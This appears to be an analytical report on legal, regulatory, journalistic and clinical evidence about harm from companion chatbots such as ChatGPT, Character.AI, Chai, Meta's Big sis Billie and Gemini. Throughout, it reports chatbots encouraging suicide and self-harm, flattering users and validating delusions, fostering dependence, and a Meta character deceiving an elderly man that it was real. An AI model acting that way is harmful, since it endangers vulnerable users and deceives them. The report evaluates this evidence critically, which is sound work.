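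According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". Adam's family concedes in its complaint that ChatGPT answered some of his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out. But 100 referrals do not rule out a few disastrous replies, and a referral one day does not make up for advice the next day to keep something from his mother. It would be more useful to know how many of his disclosures received a referral, particularly in the last three weeks, and what else ChatGPT wrote in the same message.

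OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. In its answer, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to TechSpot, OpenAI also cited a clause that tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. This appeal to the terms of use is the weakest part of the answer. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should talk to suicidal users, so it can hardly claim that it did not expect any. Adam said that his question was for a piece of writing only after ChatGPT had told him that it could help if it was.

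In a statement reproduced by PC Gamer, OpenAI accuses the family of quoting "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling. That is a fair reason to seal a dead teenager's conversations, but it leaves the public unable to check the messages the family chose or the totals OpenAI chose against the full transcripts.

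### What the full log can prove

A jury would see more of the conversations than the public has, because under California's rules of evidence, when one side introduces part of a conversation, the other can introduce the rest of it on the same subject. Courts can also make OpenAI hand over logs quickly. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge in April 2026 gave the company until 17 April to provide a man's chat logs to his former girlfriend's lawyers. She had sued OpenAI about a week earlier and said she was in danger from him.

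Even a complete log answers some questions much better than others:

| Question | What Adam's full log could show | What else a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| What did ChatGPT write, and when? | Nearly everything | A check for deleted chats and other accounts |
| Did OpenAI's systems notice? | That there were warning signs to notice | Moderation records and testimony from staff |
| Had he been suicidal for years? | That he said so | Medical records, relatives and friends |
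| Did he act on what ChatGPT wrote? | Whether his later messages refer back to it | The other sources he consulted |
| Would he have lived if its replies had been safe? | Clues only | Expert opinion and research on similar users |

According to the complaint, after an attempt in March, Adam referred in a message to something ChatGPT had told him about the method. This shows that the information reached him and that he was thinking about it, which is stronger evidence than the order of events alone. It does not show that he would have lacked the information without ChatGPT.

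The exchange of 27 March is the best clue to what would have happened with a safer chatbot, because it shows more than that something harmful was written before a death. Adam had stated a plan that could well have led a relative to intervene, and ChatGPT talked him out of it, or at least tried to. If ChatGPT had encouraged that plan, someone at home might have learned of the danger two weeks before he died. Nobody can know whether he would have carried it out or whether the help would have worked.

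### Suicide and legal causation

Under California law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not by themselves defeat the claim, but OpenAI would have a strong defence if the evidence showed that he would probably have died at about the same time anyway.

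Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the deliberate act of the person who died, which can break the legal link between someone else's earlier wrong and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have controlled it, but can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse. The court was more willing to allow liability where the defendant had intended to cause serious distress.

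A defendant may also be liable if it had a duty to prevent the suicide. Character Technologies denied having such a duty in the Garcia case. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to church counsellors in whom a young man had confided. OpenAI can argue that it has even less of a duty than a pastor. The Raines can reply that they are suing over a product that made things worse, whereas the church was accused mainly of failing to get the young man professional help.

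Much of the argument will concern foreseeability, because an intervening act that the defendant should have expected usually does not break the causal link. OpenAI's rules on self-harm are good evidence that it expected some users to be suicidal. Foreseeability also matters to OpenAI's claim of misuse, because misuse completely excuses a product's maker only if it was too extraordinary to foresee. Less extreme fault by the user can reduce the damages. The negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post.

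### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also brought the Garcia case, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. The two groups summarised the suits in a petition published with the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

| User | Age | Alleged outcome |
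|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

All seven suits, like the Raines', concern GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that Adam used. The petition alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependency through its memory, humanlike manner, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". The Raines' amended complaint makes the same allegation in almost identical words. This repetition shows that the lawyers share a theory, but it is not independent evidence that eight people became dependent.

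The petition also attributes all eight cases, including Adam Raine's, to harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder". His parents' account of his months with ChatGPT, however, describes despair and dependence but no delusions. The petition's description may be partly strategic, because a delusional user fits the exception in *Tate* better than one who knew what he was doing. Four of the suits rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Chatbot messages that encouraged suicide would not be enough for that claim if nobody at OpenAI had acted deliberately.

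The individual logs could be more informative than these summaries. Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If his log goes back far enough before the upgrade, researchers could compare his conversations before and after it. This would keep his character and medical history constant, though other things in his life may have changed at the same time.

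### Later suits alleging dependence

Tech Justice Law, as the group is now called, filed suits for Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and the family of Mathias Habib in October 2026. Its press release alleges that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. They are recovering, so they can testify about why they kept returning to ChatGPT and which people, if any, they stopped seeing.

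Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family describes him as healthy, and the press release says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, his case lacks the long history of suicidal thoughts that complicates Adam's. But teenagers often hide such thoughts, so he may have had them without anyone knowing.

Mathias's father said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). On the back of a painting, Mathias had written, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." If he made the painting after those sessions, it is evidence from outside the chat that ChatGPT's language had entered his thinking. But he had also told ChatGPT that he was reading a book about the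 Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and some of the ideas may have come from that book. The quoted material is better evidence of possible influence on his beliefs than of dependence.

### The coordinated proceeding

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate 12 suits in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages the evidence-gathering and legal arguments that the cases share, but each case can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, another client of their law firm, opposed it, perhaps because coordination would slow their cases. Murphy also paused all 12 suits until a coordination judge took over.

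The San Francisco Focal reported that the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits by December 2026. Selection bias makes that number a poor guide to how often ChatGPT harms people. The lawyers wrote in their petition that they were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count nine states with suits of their own.

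The main legal dispute so far is again whether the chatbot is a product or, as the company argues, a service. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the negligence claims will remain. Public reports mention no ruling on it from Schulman and no trial date. Because the cases share one judge, it will be easier to question OpenAI's staff about safety tests and moderation records once for all the families. Each family will still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm in its own case.

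The clearest recent ruling came in a federal case outside the proceeding, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The bank's suit in San Francisco, on behalf of Adams's estate, concerns the same deaths. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state proceeding would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. The case does not have to wait for the other 33, so it could be the first in which a jury compares the excerpts with the full log.

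## State lawsuits and regulators' inquiries

A family that sues a chatbot company usually doesn't see the company's internal documents until discovery, and a settlement can keep them private. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law, can demand documents before suing. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026 after months of contact with the company. It was the first such case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida and eight other states have since sued OpenAI.

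### What regulators can demand

Attorneys general in most states can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents and answer questions, when they suspect a breach of consumer law. They could use one to obtain a companion chatbot company's user complaints, safety test results, warnings from moderation software and records of how long people of each age spend on the app. Reporters sometimes get such material from a leak, but they can't make a company search its files.

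The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites press figures of over 2 billion minutes of chat a month and over 20 million monthly users. That works out at about 100 minutes per user per month, or a little over three minutes a day. The average doesn't show how many users are like Carla, who spent three hours a night. The company's records could show that, as well as how many of these users are children and whether their hours fell after it introduced a notice for people who had chatted for an hour.

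Companies also run experiments in which they give a new feature to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group's behaviour with everyone else's. If Character Technologies tested its characters' memory this way, the results would show whether memory makes people use the app more, without the confounding that affects surveys. Those results would be the best internal evidence on dependence, although longer use is only one part of dependence. The public parts of Kentucky's case mention no such experiment.

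The public may not see this evidence for a long time. Kentucky law restricts what the attorney general can publish from an investigation, and the state had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. In a motion filed with the complaint, Coleman's office told the court that some of the complaint's facts came from documents the company had marked confidential. The office therefore blacked out the passages that drew on those documents in the public version, including most of the chats that had not already appeared elsewhere.

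### Whose chats does Kentucky quote?

The readable parts of the January complaint contain little that the state found itself. The most detailed conversations it quotes are those of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta, copied from their families' lawsuits. These are real users' chats, but quoting the same excerpts in a second lawsuit does not make them more representative.

Other exchanges come from people who were testing the app:

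| Evidence in Kentucky's complaint | Who was using the app | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic chats and disclosures of suicidal thoughts | Setzer and Juliana | Family lawsuits |
| A character that encouraged extreme dieting | A reporter using an account registered to a 16-year-old | Futurism, 2024 |
| A character posing as the American footballer Travis Kelce that discussed cocaine | Probably a researcher posing as a teenager | *60 Minutes*, December 2025 |
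| A suicide help message that could be clicked away | Researchers with a false age | *60 Minutes*, December 2025 |
| Messages to the company's help centre, March and June 2025 | Users, apparently both children | Company records |
| Harmful chats from 2025, blacked out until October 2026 | Unclear | Probably company records |

The complaint calls the person in the Kelce chat a "teen participant", which could make readers think a real child was offered drug advice. The state did not run any of the tests the complaint describes.

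Some of the research the state cites fits its case poorly. To support its claim that Character.AI encourages self-harm, the state quotes a passage from a Common Sense Media assessment, which warns that teenagers who trust chatbots with homework may trust them with their mental health too. That describes ChatGPT better than an app where users talk to characters, such as those from *Game of Thrones*. For its claim about isolation, the state relies on surveys, including one in which 38% of students found it easier to talk to AI than to their parents. Teenagers have always kept things from their parents, and the survey can't show whether these students now talk to them less.

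### What the October version adds

On 7 October 2026 Kentucky filed the complaint without redactions. Horwitz (2026) described the new material for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one chat, a character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a user was considering self-harm and the character encouraged it. The state dates these chats to 2025 and alleges that at least some of the users were children.

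Replies like these mishandle a crisis, no matter who was typing. Horwitz reported that it was unclear how the chats had been produced. The redactions make it likely that the chats came from the company's files, because the state had no need to hide its own tests from the public. They could be ordinary users' conversations, chats that users had reported, or tests by the company's own staff. Staff tests would be stronger evidence that the company knew about the problem, but weaker evidence that any child had seen such messages.

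According to the Kentucky Attorney General, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a character had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. The help centre replied with an automated promise to look into it. The company had already added a pop-up with a suicide helpline and a separate model for minors, so those changes had not prevented every such message. In October 2025, its chief executive spoke of the need to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet".

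The email proves that the company received a report. Because the reply was automated, it does not show whether any employee read the report, and one report among millions of users cannot establish how common such reports were. Kentucky could answer both questions with the full complaint records, which would show how many similar reports arrived, who saw them, and what the company did next. A long series of ignored reports would be very damaging to the company, but the email would help the company if staff had found the chat within a day and fixed the fault.

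In November 2026, the states quoted a figure of over 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, which probably also comes from company records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state officials cite Kentucky's complaint for the same figure as of 13 March 2025, so it was probably more than a year old by then. A company has no reason to exaggerate how many children use a risky product, so the figure is credible as a minimum. Character Technologies would find it hard to argue that it did not know it had a young audience.

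None of these records shows what happened to the users, and the company may not know. The state chose which records to quote, as the families' lawyers chose their excerpts, and Horwitz's account includes no figure for how often characters responded safely.

### The replies, and a problem with dates

Character Technologies said in January that the safety of its users was its "highest priority". In The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, a spokesperson said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for under-18s. The company was disappointed that Kentucky had sued instead of continuing their discussions. It did not immediately respond to Reuters about the October filing.

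Removing open-ended chat for minors is a substantial change that weakens the case for an urgent court order. Kentucky responds that children can still get access by entering a false birth date, and that the company could reverse a voluntary policy at any time. The state also objects to Stories, a feature that lets minors create scenes between characters, including some romantic or violent scenes. Neither side has published figures on how many minors still access open-ended chat.

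A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but not Google. The founders' knowledge of the risks is central to the state's account.

The dates in that account conflict. In June 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot model both founders had worked on, was sentient. Kentucky alleges that Google then decided not to release LaMDA, and that the founders left despite knowing this and "immediately founded" their company. But the same complaint says they founded it in 2021, so they can't have left because of the controversy over the engineer's claim, although they did release Character.AI three months after it.

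The state also alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google had considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the interview that the complaint quotes at length, he made a milder guess, that large companies worry about products that "can say anything" and weigh the risks against the possible gains. Those risks could be danger to users, but they could equally be embarrassment for Google. Emails from the time would be much better evidence of what he thought.

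### Winning without proof of injury

The main one of Kentucky's five claims is that the company's conduct was unfair and misleading, especially its public statements about safety. Three others concern children's data and privacy, and in the last, the state asks the defendants to give up profits they made unlawfully. None of the claims is for the death or injury of a particular person, whereas Megan Garcia had to argue that the app caused her son's death.

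In general, a company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. Suppose the company behind Carla's app advertises that its characters direct anyone who mentions suicide to a helpline, but its internal tests show that they fail to do so in three conversations out of ten. A state could prove deception with the advertisement and the test results. It would not need Carla's medical records, and it could win even if nobody had been hurt. Conversely, a company that warned its customers frankly about a dangerous chatbot might hurt some of them without deceiving anyone.

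The wording of each safety claim therefore matters. In early 2024 Character.AI's website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky treats this as a promise. The company can answer that "should" expresses an aim, and courts often excuse vague boasts because no sensible customer relies on them. The state probably has a better argument in its allegation that the company never told parents that characters might insist they were real or encourage self-harm. If internal records show that the company knew this, its silence is harder to excuse than the website's statement.

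Harm is still relevant to the case. Under Kentucky's statute, "unfair" means unconscionable, and the state argues that the company caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Evidence that users were injured would strengthen that argument, but the state could also cite money they spent or private information they disclosed.

Kentucky is asking for a penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation, along with Character.AI's profits and a permanent order against misleading conduct. If the state wins, the jury might have found only that the company's statements were misleading, though headlines may well say it found Character.AI harmful to children.

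In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), two partners at O'Melveny, a law firm that advises companies, noted in May that other states could easily copy this approach and predicted that more suits would follow. They also pointed out that Motley Rice, the private firm representing Kentucky, had played a leading role in the litigation over opioids and social media. A firm with that history has an interest in presenting a new product as another case of a familiar harm.

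### The attorneys general and the bankruptcy

Other states had been investigating Character.AI without suing. Their investigations became public on 14 October 2026, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, when 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a formal notice of their concerns. Several had begun investigating because of the Garcia case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

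According to Bot Mutiny, the states told the court that the investigations had identified possible violations over self-harm content, weak age checks, misleading safety claims and characters that posed as licensed professionals. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before the bankruptcy. They asked that any buyer provide crisis safeguards, keep restricting minors' chats and remove characters that claim to be therapists or doctors.

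The notice is better evidence of how seriously officials take the risks than of the harm. A possible violation is a prosecutor's view of what a court might decide, and the notice includes no reply from the company. It also mixes findings from the investigations with published work. For example, it includes a "therapist" character's promise that anything the user shared would stay between them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, traces the promise to testing by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. The promise was false because the company stores the chats, but no distressed user is known to have received it.

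By November the states were objecting to the sale itself. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers included none of the nine conditions they had set. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states' objection also revealed that the data on offer included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The public summary does not specify what kind of risk the scores measure, but if they measure signs of suicidal thoughts, a dated score could show that the company's software had detected the danger to a particular user before anyone outside the company did.

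The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The states want every user to have the chance to delete their data before it is sold, which is reasonable when the data includes private disclosures to a chatbot playing a therapist. But courts and researchers can't use deleted chats to find out how the characters behaved. The company must normally preserve records relevant to a lawsuit it already faces, so Kentucky's case may protect some of the chats. Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, although Kentucky would have to seek payment of any penalty alongside the other creditors.

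### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the day of the bankruptcy notice, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix say Florida's suit is based on similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. They contrast this alleged behavior with the company's reassurances to parents, including the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also argue that its safeguards are easy to get around and that insiders had warned of the dangers.

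The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, keep them chatting and make them dependent. The families' theory about GPT-4o is similar, but each family has to show that a particular person became dependent and was harmed. A state could instead argue that OpenAI misled the public by calling a product trustworthy while designing it to be hard to stop using.

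The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. An error in one of those passages would appear in all eight complaints, so the suits should not count as eight separate investigations.

Much of the argument will be about intent, and the public record on that is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but that some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI therefore released the update with evidence that users could prefer a more flattering model and some warning of a problem, which supports a charge of carelessness. The record does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, and the quick withdrawal suggests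 that there was a limit to how much flattery the company would accept.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A state would find it harder to argue that the company was hiding the problem after that. For the period before the admission, the important question is when OpenAI's staff found out, which internal test results could answer.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

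The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, opened a broader inquiry on 11 September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. It did not send one to Replika's maker, Luka.

The FTC opened the inquiry because of the possible effects on children and teenagers of chatbots that act as companions. It used its section 6(b) power, which allows it to demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked each company how it makes money from users' engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it tests for harmful effects before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations.

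The FTC's orders put similar questions to competing companies, so the answers could allow comparisons that no single lawsuit offers. They should show, for example, which companies test how their chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers. Australia's eSafety regulator has already compared four companion services in this way. But companies describe their own practices in such answers, and a chatbot may not follow the safety policy its company describes, so the answers need checking against tests and logs.

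FTC studies are also slow. The agency's inquiry into social media and video streaming services began in December 2020 and led to a staff report in September 2024. When the O'Melveny lawyers reviewed chatbot enforcement in May 2026, they mentioned the companion inquiry but no findings from it. The orders are evidence of official concern, but receiving one does not imply that a company did anything wrong.

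### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved faster, ordering Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. Its reasons included the risk to children and emotionally fragile people from Replika, an app meant to affect their mood. The authority cited press reports and tests in which Replika gave replies unsuitable for children. It also found that the app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender but did not check their age, and did not block users even if they said they were underage.

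In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and announced the decision the following month. The fine addressed narrower concerns than the emergency order had. Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data as of February 2023, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no age checks at that time, although it said it excluded minors. The age checks it added later were still flawed. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model.

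Unlike the American complaints, the Garante's fine was a decision by a public authority after an investigation in which the company could respond. It is good evidence that Replika had let children use the app without checking their age. The Garante did not have to decide whether any user had become dependent on a companion or withdrawn from other people, because European data protection law would have allowed the same fine even if none had.

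## Journalism and clinical case reports

Unlike regulators, journalists and doctors usually start with a person who has come to harm and try to trace what led to it. They can also look at evidence outside the chat, such as a death certificate or a patient's response to treatment.

### A death in Belgium

A Belgian health researcher in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023 after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. His widow found the conversations on his computer and phone and shared them with the newspaper La Libre. The newspaper interviewed her for about two hours and withheld the couple's names. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reproduces the last exchange but does not specify whether the reporter read all the conversations.

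Eliza told the man that his wife and children were dead, that he loved it more than his wife, and that the two of them would live together in paradise. In their last exchange, it asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. It did not direct him to help. Eliza clearly mishandled the crisis, and the reporter could confirm this by reading the messages.

The evidence of dependence and isolation comes mainly from his widow. She compared Eliza to a drug that he took refuge in morning and evening and could no longer do without. But by her account, Eliza did not start his isolation. He had been growing more anxious about climate change for two years and had cut himself off from his family to read about it. About a year before his death, his widow urged him to go to an emergency department, where a psychiatrist saw no reason to keep him.

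She is certain that he would be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally thought so too. The psychiatrist's opinion deserves some weight, but La Libre does not explain the reasoning behind it. Because the man is anonymous, other reporters could not easily check his medical history.

Chai's founder told La Libre that his team was working on safety and that users who mentioned suicide would now see a message directing them to a prevention service, according to Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. Reporters at another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, had meanwhile posed as a depressed user, and a character they had created on the app encouraged them to kill themselves. Co-founder Thomas Rialan replied that the company had never intended to hurt people, according to a translation of their article, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. A few days later he sent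 them a screenshot of the new warning, which doesn't show how reliably the warning appears. Australia's eSafety regulator later found that Chai was not directing users to support services when it detected self-harm in their messages.

### The retired chef and Big sis Billie

Horwitz (2025) had a complete chat log, only about a thousand words long, for *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript.

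The transcript is less one-sided than the article's headline. Wongbandue first suggested that Billie visit him, and when the character later offered to come that weekend, he proposed going to her instead. But he repeatedly asked whether she was real, and the character replied, "I'm REAL", and gave him a New York address and a door code. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. The character's first few messages had pushed an opening disclaimer off the screen.

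Horwitz also had evidence from outside the chat. The death certificate listed neck injuries as the cause. Wongbandue's family said he had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost near his home and was waiting for a dementia screening. On the day of the trip, his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him.

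The messages almost certainly caused the trip. He had nobody else to visit in the city, and his family found no other explanation in his calls and texts. If the character had answered truthfully when he asked whether it was real, he might well have stayed home, as his daughter believes. Whether Meta should be held responsible for the fall is less clear, because a confused man could have fallen on any evening walk. The case doesn't fit the three main harms well. A thousand words of chat are poor evidence of dependence, his social life had shrunk years earlier, and he disclosed no suicidal thoughts. The case mainly shows that a character deceived a vulnerable man about whether it was a person.

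Meta declined to comment on the death and said only that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. It confirmed the authenticity of an internal rulebook of over 200 pages that Reuters had seen. The rulebook placed no restrictions on characters claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept the rules that allowed them with adults. Four months after the death, Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates. The rulebook and the later chats make it unlikely that Wongbandue's conversation was a rare malfunction.

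### Two thousand pages of Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old businessman in Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after several weeks in which he came to regard Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife. His father found the chat log, which filled 2,000 printed pages, and sued Google in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal's first article on the case, reprinted by To Vima as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, draws on transcripts the newspaper reviewed. The article doesn't identify who supplied them, though his father or his father's lawyer seems most likely.

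The Journal later published an analysis of the log, which counted more than 4,700 messages, according to NDTV (2026). According to *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026), a Daily Citizen article published by the Christian group Focus on the Family, Gemini tried to break the fantasy at least 12 times and gave a crisis line seven times, once apparently after Gavalas had died. The reporters must have had all or nearly all of the log to count messages over the whole relationship.

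Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis line "many times". By the Journal's count, he saw at most six or seven referrals in more than 4,700 messages. In the log, Gemini gave safe replies but abandoned them when he protested. When it told him that it could not feel love as a human does, he objected, and it immediately answered that it was his wife. In his last four hours, he brought it back into character at least four times.

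The log provides less evidence about his life outside the chat. According to the lawsuit, Gemini sent him to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a robot that could serve as its body. He told Gemini that he had gone there, but we can't confirm this from the log. The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini suggested he could not trust his father. In late September he abruptly quit the family business and "went dark", as his father put it.

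The evidence of isolation is stronger here than in the Setzer case because the withdrawal was sudden and, by his father's account, out of character. He had no known mental illness, but he had recently separated from his wife and turned to Gemini partly for comfort over the separation. An undetected illness could also have caused both the long conversations and the withdrawal.

Allan Brooks, one of the people now suing OpenAI, sent The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. It ran to more than 3,000 pages, with 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT, according to DT Next's reprint of the article, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The reporters showed parts of it to outside experts and to OpenAI, which said it was working on role play and investing in better model behaviour. Brooks's case is about delusions more than companionship, but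 unlike Gavalas, he was alive to tell reporters what he had believed at the time.

### One patient in San Francisco and 38 in Denmark

Doctors look for three patterns when they suspect that a drug has caused a side effect: the symptoms begin after the patient starts taking it, improve when the patient stops, and return when the patient resumes. The same patterns can help them judge whether a chatbot has caused a patient's symptoms.

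In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her doctors read her chat log, in which ChatGPT told her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital, but the delusions returned some months later, after she had started using ChatGPT again.

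Each of these patterns has another possible explanation. Before the first episode, the patient had slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. In hospital, she was away from the chatbot but also received antipsychotic medication. Before the relapse, she had stopped taking that medication and was again short of sleep. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have required changing one thing at a time, but her doctors could not ethically have left her psychosis untreated to do that.

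The case does suggest a plausible mechanism. If someone told a friend at 3 a.m. that they were in touch with a dead brother, the friend would probably be alarmed and tell them to go to bed. A sycophantic chatbot can encourage the belief and keep the conversation going, and the lost sleep may make the psychosis worse. The woman's log supports the first part of this explanation, but it can't show how much the reassurance contributed to her illness.

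Olsen and colleagues searched a Danish psychiatric service's clinical notes for mentions of chatbots, read the matching entries and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have done harm. These notes have an advantage over press cases because clinicians wrote them during ordinary care, and nobody had to contact a reporter or a lawyer. But the patients were already receiving psychiatric treatment, so reverse causation is hard to rule out. The total also doesn't show how common such harm is, even among patients, because clinicians may not ask about chatbots and may be more likely to record a patient's use when it worries them.

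### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians read each account and recorded which symptoms and consequences it clearly described.

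| Feature clearly described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Intensive chatbot use | 14.7% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| Lost sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% | 4.3% |

The two columns cover different people. People who wrote about themselves were younger, with a median age of 30 compared with 38 in the other group, and were about four times as likely to mention companionship as a reason for using the chatbot.

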